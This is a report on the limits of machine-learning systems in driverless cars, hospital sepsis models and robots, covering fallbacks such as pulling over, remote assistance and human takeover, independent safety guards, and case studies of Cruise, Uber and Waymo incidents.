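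Liu and Feng's proof relies on two assumptions that are unlikely to hold at the same time for a car's driving software. The pushes from ordinary frames should cancel out once the model drives well in ordinary conditions, but by then those pushes should also be small. Liu and Feng defend the assumption of equal strength mainly for the start of training, when the model still has a lot to learn from ordinary frames. They fairly point out that neither assumption has to hold strictly, but their factor of a million is an illustration that they did not measure.

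The imbalance is well established. According to Liu and Feng, the ratio of ordinary to safety-critical examples in driving perception often exceeds a million to one, while existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from. In a 2022 version of their argument, Liu and Feng estimated that a car as safe as a human driver would travel about 100 million miles per fatal crash.

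An obvious response is to train only on the dangerous events. Liu and Feng have had some success with this in software that tests driverless cars, but they find it hard to define which events count. The program needs examples of both crashes and near misses in which the car did the right thing. Even the recording of a crash may show only ordinary driving in its first part.

Engineers could also fix failures one at a time, but Cummings calls this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" and doubts that it is practical. Every new sensor, and every new condition in which it operates, may require them to collect and label another large data set.

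Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a related argument about heavy tails, where rare kinds of event are so numerous that together they account for much of the risk. Fixing the known problems may then hardly reduce the total. In a hypothetical example, two driverless cars each fail ten times per million miles. The first car's failures come from ten kinds of situation, each causing one failure per million miles. The second car's come from 100,000 kinds, each causing one failure per ten billion miles. Both makers drive ten million miles and permanently fix every kind of failure they see.

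The first company will almost certainly have seen and fixed all ten kinds, so its failure rate will drop to about zero. The second will have seen about 100 failures, nearly all of different kinds. Its engineers will have been at least as busy as the first company's, but fixing about 100 kinds out of 100,000 will only lower its rate from 10 failures per million miles to 9.99. It would need to drive about seven billion miles to halve the rate.

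The shape of the tail matters, even if Liu and Feng are right that it is not why any single rare event is hard to learn. How much it matters depends on whether a fix covers more than one kind of situation. A car that had learned to avoid any large object in its lane could handle both the sofa and the horse without having seen either. Liu and Feng hope that models with better general reasoning will do something like this, and they note that people typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours.

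### Evidence that the gap is closing

Researchers have made progress on moving driving models between cities. *RoCA* (2025) added a component to several existing models and tested them in a city they had not trained on. For one model moved from Boston to Singapore, the component cut the collision rate by more than half, to 0.211%. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted driving models from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh without recordings of local drivers, and the adapted models did much better than unadapted ones. The 2026 experiment with SparseDrive also tested letting the model adjust itself while driving in Singapore. This removed only 8% to 45% of the added collisions, depending on the district.

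Hospital software has improved more. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies with more than 900,000 patients and found an AUC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same patients at four US health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84.

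Local tuning may not explain all of the improvement, because Epic also switched to a different type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its method. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, which looks like a shortcut, since a doctor who prescribes them may already suspect an infection. The new version still varies between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. Even with the right setting, at least 74% of the patients the model flagged at each site did not develop sepsis.

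Tuning a model on local records or adapting a car to a new city makes the new place familiar to the system. This reduces the share of unfamiliar cases but does not necessarily lower the failure rate in those that remain. Such adaptation is very useful for a company that plans to expand to Singapore, but less useful when a car meets something unexpected, such as a loose horse.

Tests on robots come closer to measuring how a model copes with changes it has not prepared for. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) altered a standard set of simulated tasks in seven ways, including the layout of the objects, the lighting, the camera's position and the wording of the instruction. Success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, and changes to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's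 starting position were among the most damaging. Changing the instructions made little difference, but only because the models tended to ignore them completely.

Some models now do much better on these tests. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six models on six of the types of change in LIBERO-Plus. Average success was 95% with different lighting, but 58% with a different camera view and 60% with changes to the robot. The most robust model, OpenPI, averaged 85% across all six types and 71% on its worst. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which did best on the unaltered tasks, fell to 40% when the camera view changed.

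Another 2026 model's losses varied even more with the type of change. According to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), its success rate fell by only 1.6 percentage points under different lighting, by 21.3 when the objects were in new places, and by 78.8, to under 10%, when the camera moved. A plausible reason is that lighting changes how a cup looks but not where it appears in the picture, whereas moving the camera changes how the arm must move to reach a given point in the picture.

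Developers have known about the LIBERO-Plus changes since 2025 and may have designed their models with these in mind. Other kinds of disturbance still cause large drops. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested several, such as hiding part of the scene and delaying the arm's movements. Three models that completed about 95% of the undisturbed tasks completed only 50% to 60% of the disturbed ones. Hiding part of the scene reduced success rates the most, to about a third of their usual level on average. Adding a distracting object reduced them much less, to 78% of their usual level.

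These results come mostly from simulations, but trials on a physical robot were similarly mixed. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a training method meant to help robots cope with new camera positions. On a task with a laptop lid, the robot succeeded in all 30 attempts with the camera in positions it had not trained with. On a harder task, which required lining up the gripper precisely with a pair of headphones, the method raised the number of successes from 5 in 30 to 14 in 30, so the robot still failed more than half the time.

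*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests software agents in abstract, game-like environments that they have not seen before, without instructions. The agents have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the environments, but as of March 2026, the most advanced AI systems scored below 1%.

The score depends on both the share of environments an agent solves and how many actions it needs compared with people. An agent with a high score would have learned new environments about as efficiently as people do, which would be evidence against the view that AI systems can only repeat what they met in training.

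Even a high score would be much weaker evidence about cars and robots. The environments are turn-based, so nothing changes while the agent works out its next move. Delays matter more in physical tasks, and in *LIBERO-MOR* delaying the arm's movements cut the models' success rates by about half. The agent also receives an exact description of its surroundings, while rain on a lens or a parked van can hide things from a car. Finally, the agent can make a bad move to see what happens, but a car cannot safely find out how deep a flooded lane is by driving into it.

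## What a system does when it reaches its limits

An autonomous system needs a fallback for situations it cannot handle. A driverless car can stop, ask a remote worker for advice, or hand control to a person on board if there is one. All three depend on the car detecting that something is wrong, and each can itself cause harm.

### Stopping or pulling over

SAE's standard J3016 uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it cannot safely continue. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual steps as slowing down, pulling over, stopping and turning on the hazard lights. The idea is that a stopped car is less likely to hit something. This works well for a broken sensor on a quiet road, but it assumes that everyone else can get around the car.

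To stop safely, a car must detect that it is in difficulty, find a place out of the way, and correctly identify what is beside it, in front of it and underneath it.

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the taxi's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. The taxi dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

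Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the crash for an outside review that Cruise later released. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software failed to detect where the woman was and misjudged both which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. These errors led the car to keep moving instead of making an emergency stop. Exponent also concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident, so the first impact may have been unavoidable. But the dragging resulted from the fallback of pulling over, which would have been reasonable after a real side impact.

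Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian. An accident record with only that information would have made the fallback look successful.

Part of the problem is that the standard does not say how safe a minimal risk condition has to be. Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum. He says a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, should arguably count as level 3 instead of level 4.

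Tandon and colleagues sort 11 publicly documented incidents by the part of the driving system that failed: perception (what the car detected), planning (the path or stopping place it chose) and control (how it carried out the plan). They list perception in five incidents, planning in six and control in seven, with seven incidents counted under two headings. Several cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather but partly blocked traffic, which the researchers classify as a planning failure. Another car stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin in 2026 and blocked an emergency medical vehicle, which they classify as a failure of both perception and planning.

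Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small. They also selected incidents in which something had gone wrong, so the list doesn't show how often stopping prevents a crash. Some entries involve problems other than stopping too readily, such as a car that drove away from police officers during a traffic stop. Still, several of the cars needed to respond to people directing traffic or dealing with an emergency, so better braking and parking would not be enough. Tandon and colleagues cite software that recognized traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but its developers tested it under controlled conditions, and it may do worse in the smoke or bad weather common at emergencies.

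### Asking a remote worker

In remote assistance, a person in an office advises the car but does not drive it. When the software has low confidence about something, the car sends a request and waits for the worker's answer, which the software uses in deciding what to do. Some companies instead let a remote worker steer and brake, which makes connection delays more dangerous.

A car that needs remote assistance often has to stop somewhere and wait for it. The remote worker can then give the wrong answer, as one did when a Waymo car met a school bus in Austin. Too many cars may also need help at once.

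On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software correctly treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote worker for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, confirmation requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in already congested streets.

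*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the most detailed public account. In the outage area, 829 Waymo cars had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. About 96% of these ended when the car drove on. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters had to move another at the substation fire before more units could arrive.

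City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA admits it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut, and thinks the incident count is too low because staff were busy with the emergency. The stoppage totals come from Waymo, which has kept the locations and durations confidential, so the city cannot check how many stoppages were serious.

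Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, because the cars recognized the dark traffic signals and had a suitable rule for them, but too few people were available to confirm its use. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

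A queue like this can form very suddenly. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car, but Tandon and colleagues mention a company with 70 on duty at a time. Suppose that 70 workers serve 840 cars and that each request takes one minute to answer. The workers can answer 70 requests a minute, so each car can get one answer every 12 minutes. If the cars need help more often than that, the average wait is:

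waiting time = 12 minutes − driving time between requests − 1 minute for the answer

| Driving time between requests | Waiting time per request | Cars in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | none | 0 |
| 11 minutes | none | 0 |
| 8 minutes | 3 minutes | 210 |
| 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 420 |
| 2 minutes | 9 minutes | 630 |

These figures are averages. Requests would sometimes bunch together, so short queues would appear a little earlier. Still, the company could handle five times its usual number of requests without much trouble, and then have half its fleet stuck if requests roughly doubled again. In this sense the fallback is itself brittle. The cars usually need help at different times because they run into different problems, but a power cut gives them all the same problem at once.

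Smith suggests some ways such a jam could get worse. A company may handle its queue badly, making delays grow faster than the staff shortage would explain. Some of the stalled cars were blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. Remote help also needs a working connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage affected cellular networks as well as traffic lights, and warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen in the road.

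When remote help fails, people nearby may have to take over. According to SFMTA, San Francisco firefighters who find a driverless car in their way try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's external speaker. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relied too much on first responders for this.

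Waymo has since changed its software so it can notify the whole fleet of a regional outage. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a company manager said the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check at those junctions. Another emergency that confuses many cars at once could still overload the remote assistance staff.

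### Handing control to a person

Before a person in the car can take over, the system has to detect a problem and sound an alert. The person then has to look at the road, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out, all while the car is still moving. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre (2016) argues that the damage a failing system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long a person takes to correct it. An operator who must approve each shot has a chance to catch a weapon's error first, but a weapon that fires unless a supervisor stops it may already have hit something by the time the supervisor understands the problem.

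"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why people can be poor backups for automated systems. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the machine. A more reliable machine can make operators less reliable, because they lose practice when they rarely do the work by hand and find it hard to keep paying attention to a machine that almost always works. When it fails, they have to take over at short notice, often in a situation that was too difficult for the designers to automate.

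A test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg on March 18, 2018, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, summarizes the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents:

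| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The car detects Herzberg. Its software then switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and cannot use her earlier movements to predict her path after each switch. |
| 1.5 seconds before | The software treats her as a stationary object and slightly adjusts the car's path. |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software identifies an emergency, but a function meant to filter out false alarms delays any action by one second. The operator gets no alert. |
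| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ends and an alarm sounds. |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes. |

At 39 miles per hour, its speed at impact, the car would cover less than four metres in 0.2 seconds. No one could have taken over in that time, so the operator could have helped only by watching the road and acting before the alarm. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and records indicate that her phone was streaming a television show.

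Bainbridge's point about attention fits this case. Uber's cars had driven the same test circuit about 50,000 times, so an operator could expect most trips to be uneventful. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it had no system for checking that they were alert. But watching a show is different from losing concentration while trying to keep it, so the crash is weak evidence about how a conscientious operator would have done. Hart (2021), in *Driverless Motor Vehicles*, argues that even a vigilant monitor cannot watch the road all the time. Hart is a former chair of the NTSB, and Uber hired him as a consultant after the crash to help it resume testing.

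The rest of her argument fits this crash less well. Loss of practice does not seem to have mattered, and the situation was not unusually hard for a person to handle. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes a dry road with street lighting, and Uber had trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers.

Relying on a human also weakened the machine's protection. Uber had not designed its software to make an emergency stop once a crash was imminent, because it assumed that the operator would step in. Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. At about 40 miles per hour, a car needs roughly 24 metres to stop, and Herzberg was about 21 metres away when the software identified the emergency. Hard braking at that moment might not have prevented the collision, but it would have made the impact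 much slower. According to Fortune (2019), Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, though this was the company's own estimate for a crash it already knew about.

The Patriot, a US air defence system, provides better evidence about lost practice. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 (CNAS, 2017), killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reported that the system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

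The board judged the Patriot a substantial success against real missiles. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and at least eight of these engagements succeeded. The system was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust its software. That would make sense in a heavy missile attack, when there is little time to question each warning. In Iraq, though, the nine missiles came amid about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

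Two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, the same rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives. If the system had made the same two errors during an attack by 900 missiles, the rate would have been about 0.2%, and operators who trusted the software would almost always have been right. The same training was much more dangerous in Iraq because nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

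According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". This supports Bainbridge's claim that people lose skills they do not use, but the briefing attributes the loss to the army's choice of training, not to automation. Better-practised officers might also have lacked the information they needed to overrule the system. The board found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly and that Patriot units had weak links to other forces.

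The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. This could prevent some mistakes about friendly aircraft, but extra human decisions take time, and operators have little time when many missiles arrive at once.

### Making failures rarer and milder

A developer can keep a system to a narrow domain, add an independent safety check and withdraw the system before conditions get bad, rather than wait for it to get into trouble and then rely on one of these fallbacks.

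A narrow domain can make safety much easier to establish. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. Conventional navigation can check the drone's position and conventional guidance can take over if it leaves, so neither task has to rely on machine learning. An isolated track would also make safety easier to establish for a driverless shuttle, as it does for the Docklands trains, but the shuttle could then serve only places with a track.

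An independent check, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard, monitors the main system and overrides it when it is about to break a safety rule. In a nuclear power station, for example, the ordinary control system runs the plant, a second system intervenes if the plant leaves a safe range, and a third shuts it down. The second system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

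Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for cars. Suppose the main software identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency system might detect only an unknown obstacle and brake hard at the last moment. A separate safety system could detect the obstacle sooner and change lanes, so the car would not need to brake so abruptly.

A guard is much harder to build for a car than for the drone. If it uses the same picture of the road as the main software, it will miss any pedestrian that the main software misses. If it has its own simple sensors, it may intervene too crudely or too often, or cover only some kinds of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. A more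 sophisticated guard could do better, but it would probably need machine learning to interpret the scene, and engineers do not yet know how to guarantee that such software is accurate enough.

Two systems may also fail together. If a car's main software and its guard each miss one obstacle in 10,000, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only one obstacle in 100 million. But some scenes are hard for any system. If the guard misses one in 100 of the obstacles that the main software misses, the combined rate is one in a million, 100 times higher. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that developers can confirm independence by testing, and ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels, as in the Cruise crash.

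A safety function can itself cause harm in a situation its designers did not foresee. Hart describes the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds damaged both engines. Just before touching down, the pilots tried to raise the nose to soften the impact. A feature meant to damp an unwanted oscillation in flight stopped them from raising it as far as they wanted. The aircraft hit the water harder as a result, and the damage let water in. The feature's designers had probably not considered a landing on water.

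Early withdrawal works best when a company can see trouble coming. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after the substation fire, but the city received the most incident reports between 6 and 8 p.m. The suspension stopped new trips but did not remove cars already on the street. Acting on a forecast would give a company time to bring its cars back, but it would also mean cancelling service more often. If the company withdrew its cars whenever the chance of flooding reached 20%, up to four out of five withdrawals would be unnecessary, and people would lose a way home on many evenings when the roads stayed dry.

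A company can't forecast a power cut, so it has to notice one as it happens. An individual car also has to detect when it has left its domain, and unfamiliar inputs are hard to recognize. The invented brittle car from earlier drives 100 unfamiliar miles in every million and fails about once on them. Suppose a detector recognizes 90 of those miles but also wrongly flags one familiar mile in 1,000. If the car stops once for each flagged mile, it will make about 1,090 stops per million miles, about 1,000 of them unnecessary, and prevent about 0.9 failures. Stopping does more harm than it prevents if more than about one stop in 1,200 leads to an equally serious crash.

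Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing driving into very small domains, such as moving in dense traffic or cruising on a highway, and giving each its own simple guard. A detector would recognize which domain the car was in and select the right guard. They think the detector's task might be simple enough to do without machine learning. That is plausible for telling a traffic jam from an open highway, but it would be much harder to recognize every event that makes an ordinary street unsafe for the car.

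The calculation also assumes that the 10 unfamiliar miles the detector misses are no more dangerous than the 90 it catches. They may well be more dangerous, because a situation can be hard to detect when it resembles something familiar. Cruise's software classified the 2023 crash as a side impact, a category for which it already had a response. A detector that looked only for events outside the known categories could have missed the crash.

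## Failures that a human would have prevented

A human-preventable failure is a harmful or dangerous failure by a machine that a stated human baseline would have avoided in the same situation. The human baseline is the human performance the machine is compared with. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 is a fairly clear example, because most drivers who had just hit someone would stop and look before moving the car again. A dangerous failure counts even if nobody is hurt, such as when a car drives past a school bus while children are getting off.

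### Average, attentive and careful drivers

Many cases are less clear, because the answer depends on which human one has in mind. On January 17, 2026, a driverless car run by Amazon's Zoox hit the door of a parked car as its driver opened it. Zoox said that contact was unavoidable. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, asks whether a human would have expected the door to open. Different human drivers might have done different things:

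- The average driver is a mixture that includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Some of them would have hit the door without braking at all.
- An attentive driver, sober and watching the road, would have braked as soon as the door moved, but might have been too close to stop.
- A careful and competent driver might have noticed that someone had just parked on a busy shopping street, and slowed down or moved over before the door opened.

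Koopman doesn't claim to know which of these fits, since Zoox has not released its video and there may have been nothing to notice.

Regulators have begun to put such baselines into law. UN Regulation 157, which an international forum adopted in 2021 for cars that keep themselves in lane, forbids the system from causing any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes how engineers decide which collisions are preventable. They simulate a skilled and attentive human driver in three types of scenario and see whether that driver crashes. The paper also found that the results can depend on how engineers set up the scenario, which driver model they choose and what they count as a pass. Two engineers who both use "a skilled and attentive driver" as the baseline could therefore disagree about whether a particular crash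 was preventable.

It is also hard to derive a baseline for attentive drivers from ordinary crash data. Looking only at drivers who were not using a phone does not rule out other distractions. Waymo's researchers cite a study that found these drivers were more likely than phone users to be doing something else distracting, so removing the phones would prevent fewer crashes than a simple comparison of the two groups suggests.

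### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo's solution was to simulate an attentive driver with a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". A conflict here is a situation that will end in a crash unless someone brakes or swerves urgently. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe NIEON in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* as a consistent, always-attentive driver of a kind that does not exist in the human population.

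The model needs a response time, which depends on how quickly the danger becomes obvious. A car that runs a red light is an obvious threat almost at once, whereas one that drifts slowly out of its lane is not. Waymo's researchers call the time between the start and end of the surprising event the ramp-up time, and fitted a straight line to data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

response time = constant + slope × ramp-up time

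After that delay, the simulated driver brakes, steers or does both. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering the constant, which is roughly like choosing a driver with faster reactions. Attentive drivers vary, so Waymo has to choose which one to simulate.

Scanlon and colleagues tested the NIEON model on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. They put Waymo's software in the place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, and it entered a conflict in 16 cases. The software prevented 12 of these crashes and NIEON prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON, and did better than NIEON in every case.

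A difference of two crashes in 16 is small, and the researchers worked for Waymo. But the consistency across cases makes it fairly believable that the software responds to sudden danger at least as well as a good human driver.

Koopman objects that the comparison starts too late. NIEON starts with the Waymo car's speed and position at the moment the conflict begins. If a driverless car drove past a school at 40 miles per hour and a child ran out, the simulated human would also be doing 40. The car could then outperform the human by braking a fraction of a second sooner, although hardly any careful driver would have been going that fast. Koopman thinks such models are useful but cannot by themselves show that a car was not negligent.

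Waymo's researchers distinguish collision avoidance (emergency braking or swerving) from conflict avoidance, which includes keeping a safe distance and slowing down where the view is blocked. They acknowledge that NIEON measures only collision avoidance, and giving both drivers the same starting speed isolates that skill.

Waymo's own results suggest that the time before the emergency, which such a test omits, matters a great deal. According to Waymo (2022), its software prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable fatal collisions in an earlier simulation without needing any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early for a car that was about to turn. A test that begins with the emergency cannot measure how often the software prevents emergencies in this way or fails to.

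In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver), developed with researchers at TU Delft. ReD simulates how a driver updates their beliefs about what other people will do, and Waymo says it can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. That would partly answer Koopman's objection, but the evidence so far is mostly about emergencies. One test in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) used the responses of 52 people in a driving simulator when another car suddenly turned into their path. It included only each person's first response, because people began to expect trouble after that. This test can show whether ReD swerves like a human, but not how much a human would slow down outside a school.

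### An example with 1,000 crashes

Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 crashes on a set of trips, and a driverless fleet makes those trips instead. The fleet avoids 850 of those crashes, repeats the other 150 and adds 30 that human drivers would have prevented. Crashes fall by 82%, from 1,000 to 180.

Someone who knows only the two totals cannot work out the 30. If the fleet adds *a* crashes, it must have repeated 180 − *a* of the human ones and avoided 820 + *a*. Any whole number from 0 to 180 fits:

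| Human crashes avoided | Human crashes repeated | Crashes added | Total for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 820 | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| 850 | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| 910 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 180 | 180 |

All four fleets could truthfully advertise 82% fewer crashes, but the share of their crashes that a human driver would have avoided ranges from none in the top row to all in the bottom row.

More detailed totals narrow the range for how many of the fleet's crashes human drivers would have prevented. If human drivers would have had five crashes in work zones and the fleet had 20, they would have prevented at least 15 of the fleet's crashes. But if both totals are 20, human drivers might have prevented all of the fleet's crashes or none.

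The number of human-preventable crashes also depends on which human driver is the baseline. The figure of 30 compares the fleet with the people who would otherwise have made the trips, including drunk and distracted drivers. Suppose an attentive driver would have avoided those 30 crashes and 60 of the other 150. By that standard, 90 of the fleet's 180 crashes are human-preventable.

To find the added crashes, investigators have to examine each crash and ask whether a human driver would have avoided it. The answer is rarely a plain yes or no, because drivers differ. Thirty added crashes could mean 30 that every driver would have avoided, or 60 that half of all drivers would have avoided.

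One weakness of looking at individual cases is that the striking ones get the attention. An analysis reported by CNN and carried by Scripps News found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly struggled with things that humans handle instinctively, such as emergency road closures. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated incidents and that the great majority of rides are uneventful. Both could be right, since the company provides more than half a million trips a week. A list of incidents can show what kinds of human-preventable failures exist, but comparing robotaxis with human drivers also requires knowing how often humans fail in the same situations.

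### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car that had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, struck a nine-year-old girl nearby. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large Chevrolet SUV ahead. The Waymo car, going 17 miles per hour, braked and hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

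Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) cites the incident as evidence of the car's safety. The company says its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 miles per hour before contact. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. If that is right, the human's car would have had more than five times as much kinetic energy at impact.

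NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) focuses on the moments before the child appeared. The regulator notes that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It opened an investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution, including whether it kept to the speed limits. The limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. At 17 mph a car covers 40 feet in about 1.6 seconds, which is long enough to speed up gently from 15 mph, so the published figures don't imply that the Waymo broke the lower limit.

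The figures do allow a rough estimate of how much a lower speed would have helped. When a car brakes steadily,

impact speed² = starting speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

The Waymo car braked from 17 mph to no more than 6 mph, which reduced the square of its speed by at least 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph, the square of its speed would have been only 225, so the same braking from the same point would have stopped it just short of her.

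The simulated human brakes later. Slowing from 17 to 14 miles per hour takes only 93 off the square of the speed, so the same driver starting at 15 would probably still have hit her, at up to about 11 miles per hour. To stop in time, that driver would have had to start at between 10 and 14 miles per hour. The exact speed depends on reaction time, because a slower car covers less ground before its driver brakes. The calculation ignores the girl's movement, which might have taken her clear of a slower car or further into its path.

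So an attentive driver going 17 mph probably could not have prevented this failure, but one who had already slowed to about 10 could have. Koopman argues in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that careful drivers would have done something like that, by adjusting to the chaos of a school drop-off or taking another route. He adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but worse safety records. His argument seems plausible for a street with a crossing guard and a queue of parents' cars, though nobody has published how fast people drive there at 8:30 in the morning. Cummings asked Waymo to release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

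Waymo's comparison is also sensitive to the response time it chose for its model of a human driver. If both cars brake equally hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the whole difference between 14 and 6 miles per hour comes from the Waymo car braking about 0.3 seconds sooner. A human who reacted about 0.3 seconds faster than the model would have matched the Waymo car.

### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

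US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. The Austin school district documented 19 violations by early December, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

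The cause was a feature Waymo had designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, a category that included public buses and school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature did no harm until a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then determine that it was in the bus's way and drive past to clear the road. Any driver who understood why the bus had stopped would have known that it was not waiting to get through.

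Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and updated every car between November 5 and 17. In December the company filed a recall that formally recorded the repair it had already made. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

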